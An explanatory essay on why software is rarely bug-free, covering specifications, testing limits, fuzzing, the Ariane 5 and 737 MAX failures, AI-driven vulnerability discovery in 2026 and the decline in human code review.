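# Why software is rarely free of bugs, and why systems that perceive the world or change themselves are harder to predict

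## What a bug is and why programs have so many

A software bug, or fault, is a defect in a program that can make it behave wrongly on some input or in some state. Engineers used the word "bug" for faults in machinery well before there were computers, as Thomas Edison did in a letter of 1878. Almost every program of any size contains bugs, even after competent people have tested it for years, so anyone judging whether a system will do only what its makers intended has to start by assuming it has some. A failure is an occasion when the running system does something it should not. A bug can remain in a program for years without causing a failure, which is much of the reason software is hard to judge.

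A very small program is enough to see the difference. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it: the factorial of 4 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, give a program for it in the programming language OCaml, which comes to this:

```
let rec factorial n =
  if n = 0 then 1
  else n * factorial (n - 1)
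```

The program defines the factorial of 0 as 1 and the factorial of any other n as n times the factorial of n − 1, which matches the textbook definition almost symbol for symbol. Yet for 30 it returns 458,793,068,007,522,304. The right answer, which the same few lines produce in another language, Haskell, is 265,252,859,812,191,058,636,308,480,000,000. The cause lies outside the program's text. On an ordinary modern computer, OCaml stores a whole number in 63 binary digits, and when a product needs more, the topmost digits are dropped without warning. The factorial of 20 still fits, but the factorial of 21 does not and comes out negative. A negative result is easy to recognize as wrong, while the result for 30 looks like any other large number.

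The bug is in the program from the moment someone writes it, but a class of schoolchildren who never go beyond 10 will always get right answers. The program first fails when someone tries 21.

Whether it is a bug at all depends on what the program was for. A specification is a statement, in words or in logic, of what the software must and must not do. If the specification is "return the factorial of every whole number from 0 up", the program does not meet it. If it is "return the factorial of every whole number from 0 to 20", the program does, and there is nothing to repair. Checking a program against its specification is verification. Validation is checking that the specification is what people needed, and the one that stops at 20 would be no use to somebody working out how many ways there are to order a pack of 52 cards. Bryan Parno, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave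 Communications of the ACM a less innocent case: a developer who means a door to open for an authorized badge writes, by a slip, a specification under which it opens when the badge fails. The software might provably meet that specification. No amount of further verification would help; somebody who knows what the door is for has to read the specification. (Specifications also leave things out. Neither version above covers −1, on which the program keeps subtracting 1, never arrives at 0, and runs until the memory gives out.)

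### Why a program is not like a bridge

A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 39, and almost certainly slightly more than 40. If the steel is slightly weaker than the engineer ordered, the deck sags slightly more. One load test therefore covers a range of similar loads, and a generous safety margin protects against many mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

The factorial program has no such neighborhoods. It is right for every number from 0 to 20, but those 21 correct answers in a row are no evidence about the next one. Changing a single character, so that the second line ends in 0 instead of 1, makes every answer 0. A margin in one place also doesn't protect another. For example, Haskell allows whole numbers of any length, and using them fixes the failure at 21 but not the one at −1.

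The classic statement of this argument is by David Lorge Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for its planned "Star Wars" missile defense program, and submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter. The first, which opens *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), explains why software in general is unreliable. Parnas begins with the older branches of engineering, which describe their products with continuous functions. Such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because a small change in input makes a correspondingly small change in output. Engineers keep every component within its normal operating range, test that it stays there, and rely on the mathematics for the rest.

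Digital systems lack that guarantee. This hardly mattered before computers, because digital devices had so few states that engineers could test them all. A computer's circuits have an enormous number of states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of a few small circuits, each of which they can test exhaustively. Software has orders of magnitude more states than the irregular parts of the hardware, and programmers seldom have reason to write it as thousands of copies of the same thing. They therefore can't test every state, or test one piece and assume the rest behaves the same way. Parnas concluded that the difference is fundamental and that better technology will not remove it.

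His claim about the bridge is slightly too strong. A continuous function can be very steep, and a slender column under a growing load stands straight until it suddenly buckles. But engineers can calculate the load at which a column buckles and stay well below it. A program's behavior can change just as suddenly at every "if" and at every limit imposed by the language or the machine, such as OCaml's 63 digits, and nobody has a list of all these points. Bernardi and colleagues add that a builder can model the forces on a wall beforehand, whereas it may be impossible to run a program in its real setting before people depend on it. The tests used instead are also software, with bugs of their own.

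Parnas saw two partial remedies. One was to divide a program into modules small enough to analyze completely, and the other was to use mathematical logic the way bridge-builders use calculus. In 1985 he thought logic could not yet handle even small systems, because the formulas were harder to understand than the programs. People have since proved some real programs correct, though it took a lot of labor. Dividing a program into modules leaves the separate problem of putting them together.

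### Size, interaction and change

Size alone makes bugs more likely. A short program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ routes through it, a little over a billion. As Parnas described it, each branch adds another way to reach a given line, each variable adds a rule about when its contents are meaningful, and the programmer has to remember all of this and eventually forgets some of it. He was arguing from two decades of experience and offered no measurements, but the rapid growth in the number of routes supports his argument.

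The parts of a program also affect each other. Ten components make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and a bug can arise from one combination even if each part works in the combinations its makers tested. In November 2026 administrators learned of such a flaw in OpenSSH, a program many of them use to log in to remote machines, and attackers were exploiting it within days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenSSH accepted any long enough password for accounts that should take no password, but only where it ran with a C library called musl and without a login module called PAM. Alpine Linux had that combination. Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat did not, so testing long passwords on those systems would not have revealed the bug.

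These parts can include written specifications as well as code. Bernardi and colleagues report that a number of women in Britain missed their final invitation to breast-cancer screening, which the official inquiry traced to the national service specifications and the IT system defining age differently. Timing matters too, because nobody can predict the order in which events from several sources will reach a program. Parnas recalls a space shuttle flight that failed to start because its computers had entered the wrong combination of sequences.

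Change is the best documented of these causes because of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has tested open-source programs since 2016 by feeding them automatically generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. Zhu and Böhme studied the bugs it found. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) reports that they saw a burst of discoveries when a project joined, then a constant rate of new ones for as long as the project continued, and that about 77 percent of the new bugs came from recent code changes. A regression is a case that worked before a change and fails after it. *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports a finding by Ding and a co-author that OSS-Fuzz discovers most regressions within a week.

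The 77 percent needs some care because the service has already searched the old code by the time of the steady phase, so its finds will lean toward new code. Old code sometimes still holds bugs that this kind of search does not reach. In 2024 Google announced a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. The company said that the existing human-written fuzzing setups could not have discovered it (The Hacker News, 2024). Still, the constant rate shows that a maintained program does not simply run out of bugs while people keep working on it.

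Parnas noted that correcting old problems often creates new ones because programmers have too much to remember about every variable, which is also why they make errors in the first place. After a run of outages at large companies in late 2026, Nikesh Arora, who heads the security firm Palo Alto Networks, partly blamed "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes", according to IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). His company sells protection against such problems, so he isn't a neutral source.

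### How many bugs people find

Nobody can count all the bugs in a sizable program. Every bug count covers only the bugs people have found, so it depends on who looked, what they looked for, and how hard they looked.

According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, as of May 2025 the service had helped identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit) and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Researchers who downloaded the underlying reports got somewhat different totals: 68,495 by mid-June 2025 in *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), and 72,660, of which 56,173 were marked "fixed", in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). The reports are good evidence because Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the rate of false alarms near zero, although they work for Google and are describing their own product.

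The figures leave out even more. Fuzzing mostly detects crashes, hangs and misuse of memory, which a machine can recognize without being given the right answer. A fuzzer run on the factorial program would soon report the crash on negative numbers but would report nothing at 21, where the program finishes normally with a wrong result. The service also covers only open-source projects, and many of them thinly. Of the 1,311 projects enrolled in September 2025, only 563 had ten or more recorded bugs. *Does Programming Language Matter?* warns against assuming that the projects with few recorded bugs are free of them, because finding almost no bugs after a long period of continuous fuzzing probably means the fuzzer is badly configured.

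The other common measure is the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalog that gives each reported security flaw a number. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 47,801 new entries for 2025 and 100,928 for 2026 up to November 21. October 2026 had 17,004, about four times as many as October 2025. Other counts differ by a few percent. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) lists 100,222 from the firm VulnCheck on November 13 and 97,664 from the site CVE.ICU the next morning.

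The CVE list includes entries that are not distinct vulnerabilities and omits many vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, a text drafted for a company that keeps its own vulnerability database, infers that at least 4,000 of the 48,175 CVE entries for 2025 do not stand for distinct flaws, since that database recorded 44,146 vulnerabilities in the year. Some researchers collect several numbers for one flaw in nearly identical programs, and the Linux kernel team assigns numbers on the principle that any bug could be a security bug. The omissions seem to be larger, as the same database holds over 116,000 vulnerabilities with no CVE number. Large cloud providers routinely repair flaws on their own servers without requesting one, as Google's threat-intelligence group explains in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*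 (2026). Bugs that are no use to an attacker do not belong on the list, however many wrong answers they produce.

It would be a mistake to conclude that programmers became twice as careless in 2026. What changed was mostly the search. Google's Chrome browser received 3,686 security fixes between January and October, against 270 in all of 2025, by the count in NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). One update in July contained 433, of which, Carrier Management (2026) reports, Google's own staff had found 401, many companies having by then turned AI models loose on their code. Some of these bugs will have arrived with code written in 2026. But a mature browser did not get nearly fourteen times worse in ten months, so most of them must have been sitting there in 2025, when the published figure was 270. (AI is not the whole explanation for the wider rise: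 APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions the clearing of backlogs, and open-source projects that nobody had examined properly before.)

Very few of these flaws are known to have led to an attack. ITPro reported that Google's group had seen attackers use 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck, which counts differently, puts the share at about 1.4 percent. The number of bugs in a system is therefore a poor guide to how often it will go wrong.

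### Three kinds of system

The programs described so far are fixed, and they take inputs such as numbers, files and keystrokes. Programmers may replace one version with another, but each version stays as it was when somebody checked it. People now have to make the same judgment about systems that perceive the world and systems that change themselves.

Software that acts on sensor data, such as the software of a self-driving car, must also handle physical situations that nobody can list in advance. Its makers therefore cannot test every situation or specify exactly the right response to each. The missile defense system that Parnas would not vouch for had this problem, because it had to tell warheads from decoys when nobody could know before the battle what either would look like. A program that changes itself, by learning after release or by rewriting its own code, may also no longer be the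 program that anyone tested or proved correct.

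## Writing down what the software must do

To tell whether a program is correct, people need a specification to compare it with. Testers use the specification to decide whether an output is right, and people counting failures use it to decide what counts as a failure. For people proving the program correct, it is the theorem they must prove. If the specification is wrong, as in Parno's example of the door, they can all work carefully and still approve a program that does the wrong thing.

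A specification usually starts as a sentence about what somebody needs. Hillel Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* gives the example "all messages are logged". This leaves open whether "all" includes messages that never reach the system, whether the same message may appear in the log twice, and whether an entry may disappear later. It also leaves open what should happen if the server breaks down while writing an entry. Each answer is a decision about what the customer wants, and different answers lead to different systems. Once people have settled these questions, they can restate the sentence as a logical condition, precise enough that two readers, or a machine, will always agree on whether a given result meets it.

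Some needs never get that far. Wayne's example is a program that distinguishes parks from birds. Anyone can explain the task to another person with a pile of photographs, but these are only examples, and turning the idea behind them into a formula is a serious challenge. (A program that has to recognize pedestrians has the same problem.)

### Sorting a list

Putting a list of whole numbers in order is a much easier thing to specify. The natural first attempt is "the output is in ascending order", which Wayne turns into logic by comparing positions in the list:

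```
for any two positions i and j in the output:
    if i < j, then output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of numbers in the wrong order. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The condition describes the output but does not connect it with the input.

One might add that every number in the input must appear in the output. That rules out the empty list, except when the input is empty too, but given 3, 1, 3 a program could still return 1, 3, or put in a 2 from nowhere. The output has to contain exactly the input's elements, so the missing condition has to count them:

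```
for every number v:
    v occurs as many times in the output as in the input
```

Together the two conditions allow only one answer for each input. The smallest number has to come first, as many times as the input contains it, then the next smallest, and so on. The programmer can still use any method of sorting.

A small change in the task can leave the written requirements incomplete. If a clinic sorts its patients by age, two patients aged 54 can come out in either order. A receptionist may expect the one who arrived first to stay first, but the program doesn't have to keep that order unless somebody writes it down as a requirement. The two conditions also don't limit how long the program may take.

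A reviewer can find such gaps by looking, as a lazy or malicious programmer might, for a useless program that meets every word of the specification, starting with one that returns nothing. The reviewer can also look for good results that the specification forbids. If the sorting specification used < instead of ≤, no program could meet it for the list 3, 3, because one condition would require both copies in the output and the other would forbid two equal numbers.

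This takes imagination, so reviewers of safety-critical systems also use lists of things people tend to forget. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* includes one such list, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues. Its first question is whether the specification covers out-of-range values for every input. The second is how long the software should wait for an expected input that never arrives, and when it should start counting. The factorial program's specification fails the first check because it doesn't cover −1.

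### The loss of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Investigators recovered two of the computers involved near the launch site and later reproduced the failure in simulation, so there is little doubt about the causes. The fullest public account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and the other ready to take over. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch by finding north and the direction of gravity while the rocket stood still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this let the ground crew halt a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment,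 which took at least 45 minutes. The feature had been used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit number, which can be very large, to a 16-bit whole number, which can't go above 32,767. Engineers had searched the code for operations like this that could fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal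 speed five times as fast.

About 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted into 16 bits. The standby unit detected the error and shut down. The active unit was running the same program on nearly the same measurements, and about a twentieth of a second later it also shut down and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned to more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system went off.

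The Ariane software was written in the language Ada and, unlike the factorial program, it detected that the number was too large. If it had carried on with a nonsense value, the rocket would probably have survived, because nothing in flight needed the result.

The unit shut down because its specification required it to. After any exception (an error that the software detects while running), it had to report the failure, store the details and stop its processor. The engineers who chose this rule were thinking of random hardware faults. The rule makes sense for those, because two units seldom break at the same moment, but a design error is present in both. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it." Anyone working through the checklist would have found that the specification covered this kind of error, but the response it required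 was unsuitable for a design error.

The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board considered this the main reason nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Such a test, done on the ground with simulated signals, would have exposed the failure. The Board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, listing every unstated assumption in the code about the values it would receive, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimate.

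### Software that did what it was told

Ariane 5 had both a coding weakness and a bad specification, but in the Boeing 737 MAX the problem was more clearly the specification. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the airplane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing dangerously high relative to the airflow. As designed, MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, although the airplane had two, and it could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. In October 2018 off Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the airplane crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. Because the software largely did what Boeing's requirements called for, checking the code against them more thoroughly would not have prevented the crashes. A reviewer might have prevented them by asking what should happen when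 the sensor is wrong.

Some organizations now require an answer to that question. NASA (2024) holds that complex programs are hard to prove free of hazardous behavior, so it requires crewed spacecraft to be able to limit the harm when such behavior occurs. A separate NASA bulletin lists manual override as one way to do this. It also notes that designers usually install one primary flight program, even when they copy it onto several computers, as Ariane's designers did.

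### How often the requirements are to blame

Two famous accidents can't show how common this is. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Iowa State University, examined the software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She counted 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project's methods that had made the mistake likely.

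The most common errors were functions that were present but did the wrong thing, which made up 52 percent of the errors on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo. In other cases the programmers had left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Some faults were in how the software interacted with other components. Others came from a wrong value in a condition or a limit. These last faults were especially dangerous, since 73 percent of them were safety-related.

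Lutz found that the main human cause, apart from the interface faults, was that developers had not recognized or understood a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, the requirement was missing. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the developers and other teams, often the systems engineers. Errors that did not affect safety more often began later, in the design.

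Her counts probably overstate the share of requirements errors among all the mistakes programmers make, because they cover only errors that survived until integration and system testing. By then programmers will have caught many ordinary slips in code. But someone judging a finished system is concerned with the errors that survive.

Later evidence agrees with hers, though much of it comes from the same agency. A review described by NASA (2013) identified 130 root causes of software trouble on spacecraft and traced most of them to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, and a minority to coding errors. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, claims that in software generally, errors are at least as common in specifications as in code, but it gives no figures.

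Lutz recommended looking for hazards early, encouraging informal contact between teams, and adding formal specifications to those written in ordinary language. These measures will not produce a complete list of requirements at the start. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers working on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after the systems are in use.

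### How much to write down

A full specification would avoid the danger of missing requirements by covering everything the program should do. For sorting, two short conditions are enough, and a fast sorting program is longer than that. But the full specification of a program that calculates income tax has to contain every rate, exemption and special case, so it may be as complex as the program and just as likely to contain mistakes. Trying to prove that the program meets the specification is still useful, because a mistake in only one of them will show up as a disagreement. If both contain the same misreading of the law, however, the proof will succeed even though the program is wrong.

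Writing specifications also takes considerable labor. The article in Communications of the ACM argues for shared specifications of basic components, such as compilers and the cores of operating systems, which many projects could reuse. Its estimate, which comes from people who want the work done, is 100 to 120 person-years for 8 to 10 specifications.

The usual reply is that even a partial specification can be useful. It covers only some of what the program must do, and usually rules out things nobody would ever want, such as crashing or leaking a secret key. Wayne points out that a customer who can't yet say what the software should do can still say that it shouldn't crash at random or have security holes. For a sorting program, a partial specification might be that it always finishes and never writes outside its own memory. Some programming languages build in conditions like these. Rust,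 for example, checks that programs use memory safely, so programmers don't have to write that condition for each program.

A program can meet a partial specification and still be useless. The program that always returns an empty list never crashes, and a door that never opens never lets in a stranger. Some partial specifications are also less simple than they look. To specify that a program never leaks a key, somebody has to decide whether timing counts as a leak, because an attacker can sometimes work out a key from how long the program takes to use it. Wayne gives the specification of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, as "this will never miscompile", which is exact only if somebody has first defined what every C program is supposed to do. Gaps like these are one reason even verified software can contain bugs.

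Still, even a short, partial specification can help engineers see where a program might fail. One example is "No conversion ever produces a number too large to store." The engineers who found seven variables at risk in the Ariane software had in effect checked their code against this condition. They identified the conversion that later destroyed the rocket, but left it unprotected because of an assumption that held only for Ariane 4.

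## Testing the program

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the specification requires. A wrong result reveals a bug, usually in the program and sometimes in the test. A right result shows that the program handled that input correctly on that occasion, and the tester has to judge what this implies about untested inputs.

### Why nobody can try everything

Testers can check a small enough function completely. If it takes a single 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that runs a billion tests a second finishes them in under five seconds. But every extra binary digit doubles the work. For one 64-bit number the same computer would need 585 years. A function that adds or compares two such numbers is far out of reach:

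```
possible inputs:  2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38
time needed:      3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^9 per second
                  ≈ 3.4 × 10^29 seconds ≈ 10^22 years
```

This is several hundred billion times the age of the universe. A billion computers sharing the work would still need about ten trillion years, and most programs take far more than two numbers as input.

Timing adds more cases. Suppose a program has two threads, which are parts that run at the same time, and each performs ten steps. The computer can mix the steps in any way that keeps each thread's own steps in sequence. Choosing which ten of the twenty places go to the first thread settles the whole order, so there are 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orders. A third thread of ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. A bug may appear in only one of these orders, and testers usually can't choose the order, so running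 the same test a thousand times may just repeat a few common ones. (Tools that try to check every state of a program face the same growth, which their makers call state explosion.)

Testers therefore try a sample and assume that the program treats similar inputs alike. Stephen Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, shows that this assumption can fail even for a tiny program. He studied Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write one digit at a time on a tape, following a short table of rules. He put a number n on the tape in binary, ran the machine, and read the number it left. One machine, with only four internal states, leaves n + 1 for every number up to 62, but for 63 it leaves 72 instead of 64.

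Wolfram found this machine by searching through all the machines of its size, about four billion. More than nine million compute n + 1 correctly, and he reports that a first bug as late as 63 is very rare. Nobody designed the machine to add 1, so it doesn't show how often such bugs occur in programs that people write. But the late failures follow a pattern that a tester could use. The riskiest inputs are numbers like 7, 15, 31 and 63, which are all ones in binary, so adding 1 means carrying through every digit. In a smaller machine, Wolfram traced the fault to extra movements after the machine carries through three ones. A tester who thought about carrying and tried 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 would have found the four-state machine's bug in six tests, instead of the 64 needed when counting up from 0.

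The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Alastair Donaldson (2026), who works on both testing and proof at Imperial College London, calls this obvious. It is true of any program too large to test completely, but testers can control which bugs they are likely to find.

### Choosing the tests

Programmers write many tests by hand, each consisting of an input and the answer it should produce. For the factorial program, somebody might pair the input 0 with the answer 1, and 4 with 24, then try the edge cases: the largest number the specification allows, the next one up, and −1. These tests are good at catching simple misunderstandings, and a person who knows the subject can aim them at the riskiest cases. They miss cases the writer didn't think of, and a programmer who writes the tests has often forgotten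 the same cases in the code. Teams also keep every test that has exposed a bug and run it again after each change, to catch regressions.

Teams measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during tests, to find out what their tests have missed. Lines that never run may contain errors that the tests can't reveal. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Tony Hoare (1996) cites reports that the standard regression tests of large systems ran less than 30 percent of the code. Testers who raised coverage toward 100 percent kept finding errors up to the last line, so the effort was worthwhile, though it reportedly raised costs about fourfold for critical space software.

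Tests with full coverage can still miss bugs. Two tests of the factorial program, with 0 and 4, run every line and pass, but a line that works for 4 gives the wrong answer for 21. Coverage figures also can't show that a program lacks necessary code, such as the checks on incoming data that Lutz found missing from spacecraft software.

Fuzzing tests a program on inputs generated by a machine. Many fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and alter those further. They try inputs no person would think of, and they work on very large programs. Donaldson had spent about twelve years mainly on formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying programs and proving them correct, before he turned to fuzzing. His student Christopher Lidbury built a tool that generated random programs in OpenCL, a language for graphics processors, and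 fed them to OpenCL compilers, which translate programs into instructions the machine can run. The tool found more than 50 bugs, most in commercial products. Donaldson recalls no false alarms, which had been a recurring nuisance with his proof tool.

A fuzzer needs help with inputs that have a strict form. A compiler, for example, rejects random text before it reaches the parts where the interesting bugs are, so somebody has to build a generator that writes valid programs. Rare values are also hard to hit by chance. If just one 64-bit number triggers a bug, a billion purely random tests a second would take centuries on average to find it. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the software already was as on how good the fuzzer is.

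### Knowing the right answer

Generating a million inputs is easy, but something has to decide whether each output is right. Testers call this a test oracle. The oracle for a hand-written test is the answer the programmer worked out beforehand. The oracle for ordinary fuzzing is usually a check for crashes.

A second program can also serve as an oracle. The factorial programs in OCaml and Haskell agree up to 20 and disagree at 21, so a tester who ran both would know that at least one was wrong, without calculating any factorials by hand. A tool called Csmith compares C compilers this way and has found hundreds of bugs in two of the most widely used. But a tester can't find a mistake this way if both programs make it, as when the OCaml and Haskell versions both fail on −1.

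Donaldson faced a harder case with graphics. A shader is a small program that calculates how a picture should look, and a compiler in the graphics driver translates it for the particular chip. The shading language deliberately specifies numerical precision loosely because it has to suit many different chips. Two correct compilers can therefore produce slightly different pictures from the same shader, so a tester can't write down a single expected picture, and comparing two chips would produce many harmless differences.

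His group's solution was metamorphic testing, which checks a program by comparing its outputs for related inputs. The group's tool, GraphicsFuzz, made many variants of a shader through random changes that should not affect the picture. It then drew the original and the variants on the same device. If a variant's picture looked clearly different from the original's, the compiler had made a mistake. A simple measure of how far two images differed was enough to filter out small rounding differences.

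The group found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver it tested. One bug let a malicious web page, opened in Chrome on a Samsung Galaxy S6, capture the contents of other browser tabs. In 2018 Google bought the company that grew out of the project. The team there turned the failures into permanent tests that new drivers for Vulkan, a widely used graphics standard, must pass.

The same idea works wherever the tester knows a relation that must hold. In a database, the rows where a value is above 5, the rows where it isn't, and the rows where it is missing must add up to all the rows. The factorial of a larger number must never be smaller, and the OCaml program breaks this rule at 21, where its answer turns negative. The tester has to choose the relation carefully, though. If the test checks that the factorial of n equals n times the factorial of n − 1, and does the multiplication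 in OCaml, the program passes even at 21, because the test drops the same topmost digits as the program. A metamorphic test also misses any fault that affects all the variants equally, such as a compiler fault that makes every picture too dark.

Donaldson regards such relations as partial specifications, so a program can satisfy them and still be wrong.

### Old bugs in well-tested programs

Testers can now also search for bugs with AI models, which can read code, guess where it might fail, and write an input to check. From 2023 to 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held a contest for systems that find and repair security bugs in open-source software without human help. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted the winning system to run outside the contest and tried it on eight projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz. It found ten previously unreported bugs, three of them high-severity.

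A much larger search began in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. According to VentureBeat, people had audited that code and run fuzzers against it, yet two packets of network data could crash any server that used it. The search that found this bug cost about $20,000. So a long history of careful testing is weaker evidence that a program is free of serious bugs than it seemed, even when the program has an excellent reputation.

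The AI's reports also need checking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's work with about 50 partner organizations, gives the most detailed figures. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, almost all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and the rest to be false alarms. They agreed that only 1,094 of the real ones were serious, so the model had overrated nearly a third of them.

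The 90.6 percent is also a generous measure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's rate of true findings includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers decide not to fix. In November the company lowered some of its totals after finding that many of its own reports duplicated each other. And the May figure covers only the findings that the model rated as serious, which may differ from the rest.

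Some of the software's makers have been pleased with the results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older one. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. (Both accounts come from Anthropic's update, which gives no figure for Cloudflare's rate.)

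Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have fared worse. Chin and colleagues report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because AI-written submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers with unconfirmed claims. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google sent them valid reports without fixes. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

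Repairs lag far behind discoveries. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to dashboard text posted on Openwall's (2026) security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 the figures were 5,087 and 629, so about one in eight had a known patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious in June that so few had patches and objected that the company was withholding the details. Anthropic withheld them on the grounds that publishing a flaw before its repair would help attackers, and it now releases details when each project's time to respond runs out. It also believes it undercounts repairs, since some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it. But there are also too few people to handle the findings. VulnCheck calculated that five months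 into the project only 9.8 percent had reached a maintainer, because people have to confirm each one first.

### Whether people still read the code

Most software teams also rely on code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the program. A reviewer can notice a missing requirement or a misguided design that no test would reveal. Reviewing takes time, and AI tools now write code faster than people can read it.

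*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. By the end of the study, the company was labeling about 90 percent of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while about half of all changes still got human approval without a comment. AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent and took over part of the reviewing.

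Human review at this company did not keep pace, but the effect on quality is less clear. Developers did not later undo a larger share of the changes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such counts miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may have changed less.

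*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a milder picture from a broader sample of between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter, of which 17 percent showed traces of AI by the end. The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80 percent for those without such traces and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of change. Someone told that "every change is reviewed" should therefore ask who or what does the reviewing and how often it leads to a comment.

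### Why most software works anyway

Programs fail less often than one would expect, given that tests cover almost none of the possible cases. Hoare, the inventor of the sorting method quicksort, raised this puzzle in 1996. He had done some of the founding work on proving programs correct, so he had more reason than most to expect trouble from unproved software. Crude estimates at the time suggested that professional programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Twenty years earlier, experts had predicted that unreliability would severely limit the size of programs. Yet telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare cited an analysis that attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them to software errors.

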